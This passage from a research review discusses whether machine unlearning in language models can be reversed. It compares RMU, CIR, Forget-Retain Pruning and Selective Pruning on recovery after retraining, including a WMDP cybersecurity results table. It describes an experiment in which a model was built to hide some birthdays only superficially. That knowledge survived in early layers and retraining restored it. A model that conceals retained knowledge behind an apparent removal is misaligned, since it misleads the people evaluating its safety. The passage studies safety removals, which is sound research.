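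Unlearning can also be reversible even when it damages other knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it should have kept fell to 25 per cent. Retraining still brought back most of the targeted knowledge. They conclude that the need to preserve other skills was not the reason these methods had failed to erase the facts.

A precise removal can also be superficial. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger deliberately made a model hide some invented people's birthdays while still giving other people's. They built it so that the hidden birthdays stayed in its earlier layers. Its accuracy was 35 per cent on the hidden birthdays and 82 per cent on the rest, but retraining quickly brought accuracy on the hidden ones back to 83 per cent.

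Sondej and Yang argue that collateral damage makes unlearning reversible. If a method suppresses an answer by breaking general mechanisms in the model, training on almost any related text will help repair them, and the answer will return. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, they recorded the model's accuracy on the target when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Further unlearning lowered the accuracy, but retraining raised it at most back to the recorded level, so the removal achieved before the damage began had lasted.

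This supports the argument, but all the runs used variants of one method on one set of facts. The early and late stages of unlearning may also differ in ways other than damage.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation of why some edits survive fine-tuning. If the activation entering a weight is zero on retained text, fine-tuning on that text can't change the weight, so an edit to it persists. An edit to weights that both retained and forget text use is easier to undo. The protection weakens if the person retraining the model also has some of the forget data.

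They scored how much each method's changes were concentrated on weights important to the forget set rather than the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, higher scores were associated with less recovery (rank correlation −0.78). The total distance the weights had moved was a weaker predictor (−0.36). However, the score mainly separates methods that set selected weights to zero from those that fine-tune the whole model, and it is of little use for comparing the fine-tuning methods with one another. The 30 models had also learned the target facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way are easier to remove permanently.

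Chen and colleagues then built Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) on this principle. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, alongside RMU and an older method called Selective Pruning. The retraining used only data from the retain set. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Cybersecurity after removal | Cybersecurity after retraining | MMLU after removal |
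|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| FRP | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

RMU lowered MMLU scores the least, but the model later regained most of the knowledge that RMU had removed. FRP's removal lasted, but it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. Retraining restored about 4 of those points without bringing back the cybersecurity knowledge, so restoring general ability doesn't always restore the removed skill. Selective Pruning lowered MMLU scores less than FRP did and removed less of the target knowledge, but its removal also lasted.

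FRP has a setting that makes it avoid weights important to retained data. On TOFU, using this setting preserved more general ability but made the target somewhat easier to recover through retraining, though still much harder than with RMU. *Extraction strength* is high when the first few words of an answer are enough for the model to complete it. After retraining, it was 0.157 with the setting on and 0.085 with it off in a one-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.525 for RMU. The same pattern appeared in a three-billion-parameter model.

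None of these experiments compares how much of the removed skill can be recovered with how much the removal damages the most closely related skills. The single-number German edit has no published recovery test, and the LACUNA experiment tested recovery only for facts that the researchers had planted in separate weights.
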